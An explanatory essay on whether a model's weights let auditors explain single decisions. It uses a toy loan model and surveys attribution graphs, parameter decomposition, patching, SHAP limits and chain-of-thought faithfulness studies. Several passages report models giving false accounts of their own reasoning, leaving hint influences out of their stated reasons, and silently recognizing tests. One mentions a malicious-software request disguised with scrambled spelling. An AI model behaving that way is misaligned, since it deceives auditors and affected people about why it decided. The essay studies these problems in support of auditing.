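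Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reply instead that the mechanism of neural networks was never a mystery, because people designed and built them. People also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. Experts understand pendulums and databases even though these can also behave in ways that nobody predicts. In their view, talk of black boxes relies on a vague sense of "understanding" to make AI products seem mysterious, which helps sell them.

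Guest and colleagues are right that a network contains no unknown kind of process, and that "nobody understands these systems" is often too sweeping. But everything on their list is equally true of two banks that use the same architecture for the same purpose. One bank's network may have a postcode weight of 1.2 and the other's a weight of 0, and only the first refuses our applicant. Knowing how neural networks work in general therefore doesn't answer the mechanism question about her case. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system is for, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Guest and colleagues have a strong case about purpose and basic operations, whereas the applicant is asking which procedure training produced. They do accept that the data a network stores in compressed form remains poorly understood, which brings them surprisingly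 close to the third premise.

### Reasons outside the model

Joshua Kroll, first author of *Accountable Algorithms*, later took the third premise further than the free-software developers had. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that people can always examine a system's mechanism, but that doing so distracts them from those who built it and judged it fit for use. In his view, an explanation of one decision may be a "just-so" story that makes a bad system look sensible. He prefers policies that require operators to record their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for thinking the system adequate. In his example, which resembles Felten's sock colours, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Kroll thinks a lender should reject such a model during validation, before using it to refuse anyone credit.

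Some causes lie outside the bank's own files. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than from code. Suppose lenders avoided the flagged postcodes for decades, so families there built less wealth and now default more often. An accurate table of repayments could then produce the 1.2. The weights would show that the postcode counts, and the table would show that defaults are more common there, but neither would show why.

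This supports the third premise for the origin question, and partly for the justification question, because what the bank set out to predict affects whether its grounds were good. It doesn't support the premise for the other two questions. The same steps led to −0.65, and the same changes would have got the applicant her loan, whatever history produced the 1.2. She can learn that the postcode decided her case without learning anything about past borrowers.

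Having the data doesn't automatically provide the reasons either. Lillicrap and Kording observe that one could read out every image and label in a training set to another person, who would still not understand the whole. Millions of examples pose the same difficulty that they found with millions of weights. They are more hopeful about the designers' choices, which fit into a few equations and recipes. But those choices would be the same for a bank that trained its model on repayments and one that trained it on its officers' prejudices.

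The conclusion therefore holds for a narrower kind of audit than stated. It applies to investigating how a model came to penalize a postcode, which requires knowing what the model was trained to predict and on which records. An investigator checking whether the postcode was the reason an applicant was refused a loan needs the model and her application instead.

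## Can the mechanism behind a single decision be traced through the weights?

Lillicrap and Kording left open whether experiments on a network could one day show how it works. Researchers have since traced some of a commercial language model's outputs through its internal steps, changed one of the steps, and seen the output change roughly as they expected. This is the strongest evidence that access to the weights lets people do more than rerun a model to see what it outputs. Predicting how changing an internal step will affect the result requires some knowledge of how the model produced that output.

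### Why single neurons are hard to read

In the loan model, each hidden unit has a fairly clear role: h1 is spare income, and h2 is a penalty for debt and postcode. In a language model, a single hidden unit, usually called a neuron, tends to respond to many unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

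Suppose a larger loan model has to keep track of whether an applicant is self-employed, is a student or has recently moved, but has only two neurons to store this in. It could give each fact a code:

| Fact | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1 | 0 |
| Student | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recently moved | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer looks up a fact by multiplying the two neurons' values by that fact's code, adding the products and applying ReLU. For a student, this gives 1 for "student" and 0 for the other two facts, so the network can recover all three answers from two neurons. The scheme works only if few of the facts are true at once. If all three apply to an applicant, their codes add up to zero and the information is lost. An investigator who sees only that neuron 1 is −0.5 can't tell a student from someone who has just moved.

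A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find such codes. It has many more units, called features, than the layer being studied. Training adjusts it to rebuild the layer's activations as accurately as possible while keeping most features at zero for any given input. In the example, it would ideally end up with three features, one for each fact. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers label each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

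Some researchers think neurons are usable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons can describe a model's processing as sparsely as autoencoder features do. It also reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, though that is still many neurons for one rule of grammar.

### Building a graph of one output

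Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers process the information at each token with neurons much like h1 and h2. An autoencoder describes a layer's activations but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, with sparse features in between. Researchers can then follow the connections from one feature to the next.

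*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another in producing one output token. The researchers, at Anthropic, studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024.

The first step is to build a replacement model in which transcoder features stand in for the MLP neurons. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Unlike ordinary transcoder features, each of these takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer, which shortens the chains a person has to follow. On a prompt about countries and capitals, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, and the replacement model merged them into features in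 the first layer. But if the original model does build up its answer in several stages, the shorter chain hides this.

Replacement models are not very accurate. The best one for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts, although the test left out prompts on which the original gave one token a probability above 80 percent. The second step therefore adapts the replacement to a single prompt. Researchers run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier one. They then fix these patterns in the replacement and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's. The adapted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the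 same way.

The third step calculates the direct effect of each active feature on each later one:

direct effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting it to the later one

In the loan model, these effects are the 0.9 that h1 added to our applicant's score and the 1.25 that h2 subtracted. In a transformer, the connecting weight combines many routes through the layers in between. Holding the attention patterns fixed lets us add these effects up, as in the loan model.

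Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The fourth step prunes the graph, keeping the features and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand, which takes a good deal of judgment.

The steps so far describe only the replacement model, so the last step is to test the graph on the original model. Researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies.

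### A traced medical question

The companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, includes a case fairly close to a decision about a person. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

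The graph included a group of features that are normally active in texts about preeclampsia, although the prompt does not contain that word. Features for pregnancy contributed most to this group, followed by features for high blood pressure and then those for the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the condition, including the two signs in the model's most likely answers. A weaker group of features represented an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

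Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disorders. This supports the explanation that the model asked about eyesight because the pregnancy and blood pressure pointed to preeclampsia. A doctor could understand and dispute that explanation.

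Haiku also gave preeclampsia as its reason when it continued its answer, so a reader could have learned as much from the text. But when asked to add 36 and 59, the model answered 95 and then wrongly explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed two parallel paths, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that it ended in 5. An applicant who asks a bank's language model why it refused her could get a similarly conventional but false explanation.

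Researchers can also run more specific tests by replacing features instead of switching them off. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the two-step reasoning through Texas was only part of the mechanism.

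None of these cases involves a loan, but the same method could in principle be applied to lending decisions. Suppose a language model refuses applicants from certain postcodes. Changing the postcode shows that it matters, but not how it affects the decision. A trace might show whether it does so through features for house prices or for an ethnic group, which could affect whether the refusal was lawful.

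### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample. In a medical case about a tired man with swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, but the graph did not show whether the model had weighed the two likely diagnoses.

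Some of the failures occur because the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had internally marked that option as correct, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. A prompt that asks a model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse" might well have the same problem.

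The corrections also hide part of the calculation. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7 percent, and whatever it missed appears in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were uninterpretable, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. This problem is likely to be worst for unusual inputs, and a disputed decision may well involve one.

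The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an output. Haiku has features that make it decline questions, and they are active unless it recognizes the subject. To explain why it answered a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that those features were inactive, usually by comparing the prompt with a similar one about someone the model doesn't recognize.

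For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating how ready the method is for safety audits, where it could easily miss the calculation that matters. Haiku is still the largest model that these studies have traced with attribution graphs, though it is more than two years old and far behind the best current models.

### Taking the weights apart

An attribution graph applies to one prompt, so it would be more useful to read the connections between features directly from the weights, once for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with a feature that makes the small model name a game, and many of its strongest connections led to features unrelated to games. Millions of features share the same limited space, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. The researchers found sensible connections only after they accounted for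 which features were active together, which they had to learn from activations.

Parameter decomposition avoids a replacement model by splitting the original weights into simpler parts that add up to the whole. The loan model's input weights divide naturally into two parts:

| | Income | Debt | Postcode flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A (feeds h1) | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Part B (feeds h2) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

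For an applicant with a debt of 0.3 and no postcode flag, h2 is 0 with or without part B, so part B does not affect her score. Our original applicant's score depends on both parts. The aim is to find parts so that the output for each input depends on as few of them as possible.

Researchers must also be able to remove any combination of the unneeded parts without changing the output. Suppose one part adds 0.3 to a score and another subtracts 0.3. Removing either one alone changes the score, so both count as needed under this stricter rule, even though removing both together changes nothing and could suggest that neither matters.

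Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had some success with an early version on toy networks, but it needed a lot of tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more practical version that worked on slightly larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then described work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, that applied the approach to a whole language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method found about 10,000 usable parts, and an average token needed 205 of them.

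One study examined why a language model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. Six parts of the model seemed to explain this. Four carried the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and two detected the verb "lost" and made a pronoun more likely. Removing all the other parts raised the probability to 0.895.

But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combination of other parts to remove, leaving the rest in place, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts do nothing to suppress the parts that favour other words. Even with a set of 150 parts chosen to withstand this kind of test, the probability fell to 0.443, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150. The short explanation therefore identified real steps but left out most of the mechanism. An ordinary test, which removes all the other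 parts at once, would have made it look complete.

The small explanation still pointed to a possible gender bias. Six parts were again enough to produce "his" after "The prince lost", but the ones that carried the information forward were less specific to men than those used for the princess sentence were to women. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six parts used for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may treat male pronouns as the default.

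The method has other limits. A model that keeps only the parts marked as needed predicts text about as well as the full model did after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The method's graphs, like Anthropic's, show how strongly one part influenced another, but nobody could calculate the output from the graph alone. In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers nevertheless describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. They have good results for attention layers, which transcoders handle badly, but going from 67 million parameters to many billions is a large step.

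### Training models that are easier to trace

Another option is to train a less tangled network from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using models that learned to write Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

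The researchers then looked for circuits, small parts of the network that carry out one behaviour. For each of 20 simple tasks, they deleted as much of the model as they could while it still did the task well. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model can still do the task if everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average value, and it does much worse without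 the circuit.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would therefore cause the model to make a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. This explanation is better supported than one that is merely plausible, because it correctly predicted a mistake on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it.

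Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each by hand still took a researcher about a day. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

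A bank could use a sparse model for future decisions, but this would not explain a refusal by the ordinary model it used last year. For existing models, Gao and colleagues have early results with "bridges", which translate between the model's activations and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. The sparse model is then a readable substitute, so an investigator again has to check that it works in the same way as the original.

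### Describing activations in words

Anthropic now puts some of its effort into a different tool, which describes a model's activations in ordinary words. In its announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), Anthropic says that it has learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, but that their outputs are still complex and need interpreting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the alternative. One language model receives the activations from a layer and writes a description of them. A second model tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training improves both models until the rebuilt activations closely match the originals.

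The descriptions are much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes. On a benchmark that asks AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without the model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than Haiku, before its release. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the audit found cases where the descriptions indicated that the model had recognized a test without mentioning it in its replies.

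But training selects descriptions that help the second model rebuild the activations, and these are not necessarily true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that if the tool describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, this is unlikely to be a true account of the model's processing, but nobody can rule it out. Each description also covers only one layer at one point in the text. It might reveal that a bank's model was representing an applicant's ethnicity, but researchers would still have to intervene on the model to find out whether this affected the decision.

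### What an investigator would need

All four approaches depend on activations as well as weights, and all of them involve additional training.

| Approach | Use of the weights | Use of activations | Additional data and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Running the model and calculating direct effects | On the prompt in question, and on many other texts for the transcoder | A large body of text and a trained transcoder |
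| Parameter decomposition | Splitting them into parts | On many texts, to find which parts each one needs | A large body of text and a long optimization |
| Weight-sparse training | Reading the connections in a circuit | On examples of each task, to find the circuit | A full training set and a new model |
| Natural-language descriptions | Running the model to get activations | At one layer, on the text in question and many others | A large body of text and two trained language models |

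Black-box access is not enough for any of these. But anyone with the weights can produce the activations, and the additional text needs to be the model's original training data only if the aim is to train a sparse version from scratch. For some open-weight models, other people have already done the most demanding part. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of popular open-weight models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained description tools for several.

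To trace a past decision, an investigator also needs the full original prompt and must choose which token to trace, because an attribution graph explains one token at a time and a refusal letter may contain a hundred. If the model wrote several paragraphs of reasoning before the word "refuse", a graph of that word may lead back only to that reasoning, which the investigator would have to trace as well.

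## How can an auditor check that an explanation of a network is true?

A convincing explanation of a model's output can be wrong, as Haiku's was when it described carrying the 1. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. They argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would already have to know how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need the explanation.

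An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would know when to trust the model, but the highlighted words would be unrelated to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about a judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

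An auditor has to test an explanation against the model, but no test measures faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so it matters which one the auditor used.

### Changing the internal steps

Suppose someone claims that the loan model refused our applicant because of her postcode, which acted through h2. The simplest test is ablation, setting part of the network to zero and running the rest as usual. With h2 at 0 instead of 1.25, her score rises from −0.65 to 0.60 and the bank approves the loan. This shows that h2 mattered, but h2 also depends on her debt, and ablation removes the effects of postcode and debt through h2 at once.

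Activation patching is more precise. The auditor runs the model on a second input that differs in one respect, saves an activation, and copies it into the run on the original input. An otherwise identical applicant from an unflagged postcode has an h2 of 0.05. If we copy that value into our applicant's run, her score becomes 0.55. Both applicants have the same debt, so the whole change of 1.2 comes from the postcode.

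Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the result can depend on the direction of copying. Suppose a larger loan model has two units that detect flagged postcodes, and either is enough to cause a refusal. If an auditor copies one unit's value from an approved run into the refused run, the other unit still causes a refusal. Testing the units one at a time in this way would suggest that neither matters. Copying either value from the refused run into the approved run causes a refusal, which reveals both units. If a refusal required both units, only copying a value from the approved run into the refused run would reveal them.

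Language models contain backups of this kind. Some attention components become active only when researchers disable others, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. They also stress that patching finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel's country with one about Joe Biden's will find parts that distinguish the two leaders, but not parts that recognize that the answer should be a country. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of altering the input and measuring the effect can lead to different conclusions.

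### Predicting new decisions

An auditor can also test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do with new inputs, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that long lists would cause mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version in which people try to guess the model's output from only the input and an explanation. In a related test, the auditor deletes the parts of the input that are important according to the explanation and checks whether the output changes.

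We can test the formula that explained our applicant's score in the loan model, 1.5 × income − 1.7 × debt − 1.2 × flag − 0.1, on another applicant. For a man with an income of 0.15, no debt and an unflagged postcode, the formula gives 0.125, an approval, but the model gives −0.075, a refusal. The formula is accurate for our first applicant but not for him, because h2 is switched off in his case. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation that simplifies a model to fail for some inputs, so they prefer measuring how faithful it is, and for which inputs, to demanding a yes-or-no verdict. This helps an auditor investigating one refusal, because the explanation needs to hold only for applications similar to that one.

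| Test | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets internal values to zero or to their average | White-box |
| Activation patching | Copies internal values from one run into another | White-box |
| Deleting parts of the input | Removes what the explanation calls important | Black-box |
| Prediction | Compares predicted outputs with real ones on new inputs | Black-box |

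Black-box tests are weaker for mechanisms than for what-if explanations, because networks with different internal steps can give the same outputs.

### Testing the method on a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. It had tested a great many points without allowing for how many would look significant by chance.

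*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe (a simple model trained to read information from activations) could often tell positive reviews from negative ones. Correcting for the number of comparisons would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to attribute to chance, but it can't be evidence that the network had learned to judge reviews, because the network's weights were random.

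Other researchers have found apparently meaningful sparse autoencoder features and circuits in random networks too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and counting only what the trained network shows beyond that baseline. By this standard, a sensible label on a feature is weak evidence. When researchers replaced Haiku's Texas features with California ones, its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence, because a random network would not have learned any state capitals.

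### Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution is probably the best-known kind of explanation for a single output. It scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. For images, people usually display the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied the random-network test to these maps by replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. Maps from a method called Guided Backprop hardly changed, even when none of the trained weights remained. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Such a map can highlight a bird convincingly without showing anything about why the classifier recognized it. Simple gradient maps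 did change, so they passed, but passing shows only that a map depends on the weights.

A gradient here is how fast the output changes with an input rather than a weight, so our applicant's gradients are the multipliers in her formula. They are exact for small changes but can be misleading for large ones. SHAP, a popular alternative, compares the applicant with a baseline, which may be another applicant or the average over many. It switches the inputs from the baseline's values to hers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect across those orders.

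Suppose the baseline is an applicant with the same income of 1.0, a debt of 0.1 and an unflagged postcode, who scores 1.08. If we change the debt to our applicant's value first, the score falls by 0.53, and then changing the postcode lowers it by 1.20. In the other order, the postcode lowers it by 1.05 and the debt by 0.68. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives about −0.61 for debt and −1.13 for the postcode. Apart from rounding, these add up to the difference of −1.73 between the two applicants' scores. Income gets 0 because both applicants have the same income. But our applicant would have got the loan with an income above 1.43, so a SHAP value of 0 doesn't mean that income is irrelevant to the decision.

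Changing the baseline would fix this example but not the general problem. Two models could score people on income alone and give 0 to someone with no income. Under model A, the score rises steadily to 1 at an income of 1. Under model B, it rises to 1.5 at an income of 0.5, then falls to 1 at an income of 1. If the baseline is a person with no income, SHAP gives an applicant with an income of 1 an attribution of 1 under both models, even though earning slightly more would raise her score under A and lower it under B.

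In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for attribution methods that meet two conditions. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score must depend only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, meet both conditions.

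The theorem also assumes that the inputs can vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the model could be any member of a class wide enough to include functions that bend like model B's. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class. Under these assumptions, no rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that input at all near the applicant's value.

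This guarantee covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were still close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on an exact question and then running the model many times with different inputs. An applicant who asks whether a higher income would help her would therefore learn more from a few dozen test applications than from a chart of SHAP scores, and neither requires the weights.

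### One network, several circuits

More than one explanation can pass ablation and patching tests. In the larger loan model with two postcode units, a circuit containing either unit reproduces the refusal. One auditor could report the first unit as the mechanism and another the second, and both circuits would pass a sufficiency test.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who listed every candidate explanation of some toy networks. Several circuits met the field's usual criteria at once, and so did several interpretations. A circuit can have more than one interpretation because someone has to decide what its values stand for. If one person reads a unit's high activation as "true" and another reads it as "false", the unit can compute "A and B" for the first and "not A or not B" for the second.

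Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to continue a repeated sequence, producing "D" after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". They used a standard algorithm that removes connections one at a time if the model does nearly as well without them. They ran it three times on each model for each of five sets of tokens, four grouped by how common the tokens were in the training data and one mixed. This gave 75 circuits.

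The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. Researchers would normally take such differences as a sign of different mechanisms. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by the circuits for most token sets were enough to achieve at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same set of tokens gave different circuits. When several connections can do the same job, the algorithm may remove any of them, and the ones left then look essential.

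Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to use two separate mechanisms, which the tests told apart. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. They also found that a common shortcut, which keeps all the outgoing connections of each selected component, could make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than its selected connections were.

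Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a network need not have one correct description. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one, and Williams and colleagues would judge descriptions of networks by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that comparing interpretations meaningfully requires fixing a level of detail, and that this means accepting several valid interpretations.

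Two different explanations of a decision can both be true, as "Her postcode counted against her" and "h2 rose from 0.05 to 1.25" are for our applicant. But if one auditor says that a model penalized a postcode only because of house prices and another says only because of its ethnic make-up, they can't both be right. The two explanations imply different results when someone changes the model's internal representation of house prices or ethnic make-up, so patching could help settle the dispute.

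Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding the smallest circuit that works is NP-hard, so an auditor can't always avoid the choice by reporting that circuit. No known algorithm can find it for every network without the running time growing explosively with the network's size, even for a single input and a network with few layers. Finding a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest is also intractable, as is finding the smallest set of neurons whose ablation or patching changes the output.

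Checking a proposed circuit is much easier. For one application, the auditor can run the circuit and compare its output with the model's, but checking it for every possible application is intractable. Adolfi and colleagues also give an efficient way to find a circuit that reproduces one output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, although it may include many unnecessary ones. Their results concern the worst case, but they think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks don't have a structure that makes the search easier. An auditor can therefore show that a circuit is sufficient for a particular refusal, but can rarely show that it is the smallest one.

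### Checking the reasons a model gives

Many current language models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it does not require access to the weights. To test whether it mentions what changed an answer, researchers add a hint to a question. When the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

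*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the average was 53.9 percent. An earlier test by other researchers found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

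A model's final answer is often less informative than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8 percent, neither mentioned it. If a bank's model behaved similarly, an applicant who received only the refusal letter would often miss a factor that the bank could find in its logs.

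Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to a bank's, where information may arrive in retrieved documents. They gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that matched the preference, every model was less likely to write that it was adapting to the preference when the sign came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

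*Position* (2026) describes a check that needs only queries. The auditor changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and sees whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. If a model writes that it refused an applicant because of her debt, the auditor can lower the debt. If the model still refuses her, but approves her when only the postcode changes, the stated reason was at best incomplete. A company under audit can also influence the explanations an auditor sees, for instance with a system prompt that changes what the model discloses.

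With white-box access, an auditor can compare a model's written reasons with its activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does this for models that estimate the probability of future events. It removes evidence from the prompt or inserts misleading evidence, then measures how much the stated probability and a probe's reading of the activations each change. If the inserted evidence shifts the probe's reading but the written reasoning never mentions that evidence, the auditor has grounds to suspect that the reasoning left something out.

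A probe can detect information that the model represents but doesn't use, so the auditor should follow up with patching. For the bank's model, this would mean replacing the activations that carry the postcode and checking whether the refusal changes. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used patching to score the faithfulness of models' explanations of their own answers. The more plausible explanations also tended to be more faithful, although the sample was small. Plausibility may be weak evidence of faithfulness, but a bank's model could still write a convincing letter citing an applicant's debt after refusing her because of her postcode.

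## How much of the training data can be recovered from the weights?

An auditor who asks a bank for its past loan records may not get them, but some people think access to a model's weights already gives some access to its training data. During Debian's debate, Mahinovs argued that training breaks the legal link between a model and its data, so the model is not a derivative work. Wouter Verhelst, another Debian developer, disagreed because models can often "regurgitate copyrighted works (largely) verbatim". On LWN, the commenter mirabilos called a model "a lossy compression of the input", meaning a smaller version that loses some detail, like a JPEG of a photograph.

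Verhelst and mirabilos were discussing licences, and neither claimed that an auditor would not need the training data. But if the weights contained a usable copy of that data, an auditor could look for the origin of a decision in the model itself. Researchers have tried to learn four things about training data from models, and their success has varied widely.

| Aim | What the investigator needs besides the weights | What success provides |
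|---|---|---|
| Reproducing memorized text | Usually part of the text | The text itself |
| Estimating storage capacity | Experiments on similar models | A rough limit on how much the weights can hold |
| Membership inference | The example in question and, for the best tests, many comparison models | Evidence that the example was in the training data |
| Finding substitute data | The weights from before fine-tuning and a large pool of text | Different data with a similar effect |

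### Memorized books

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a piece of training data if its weights store that piece in some form, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces it in its outputs. A model can memorize a text that it will practically never output.

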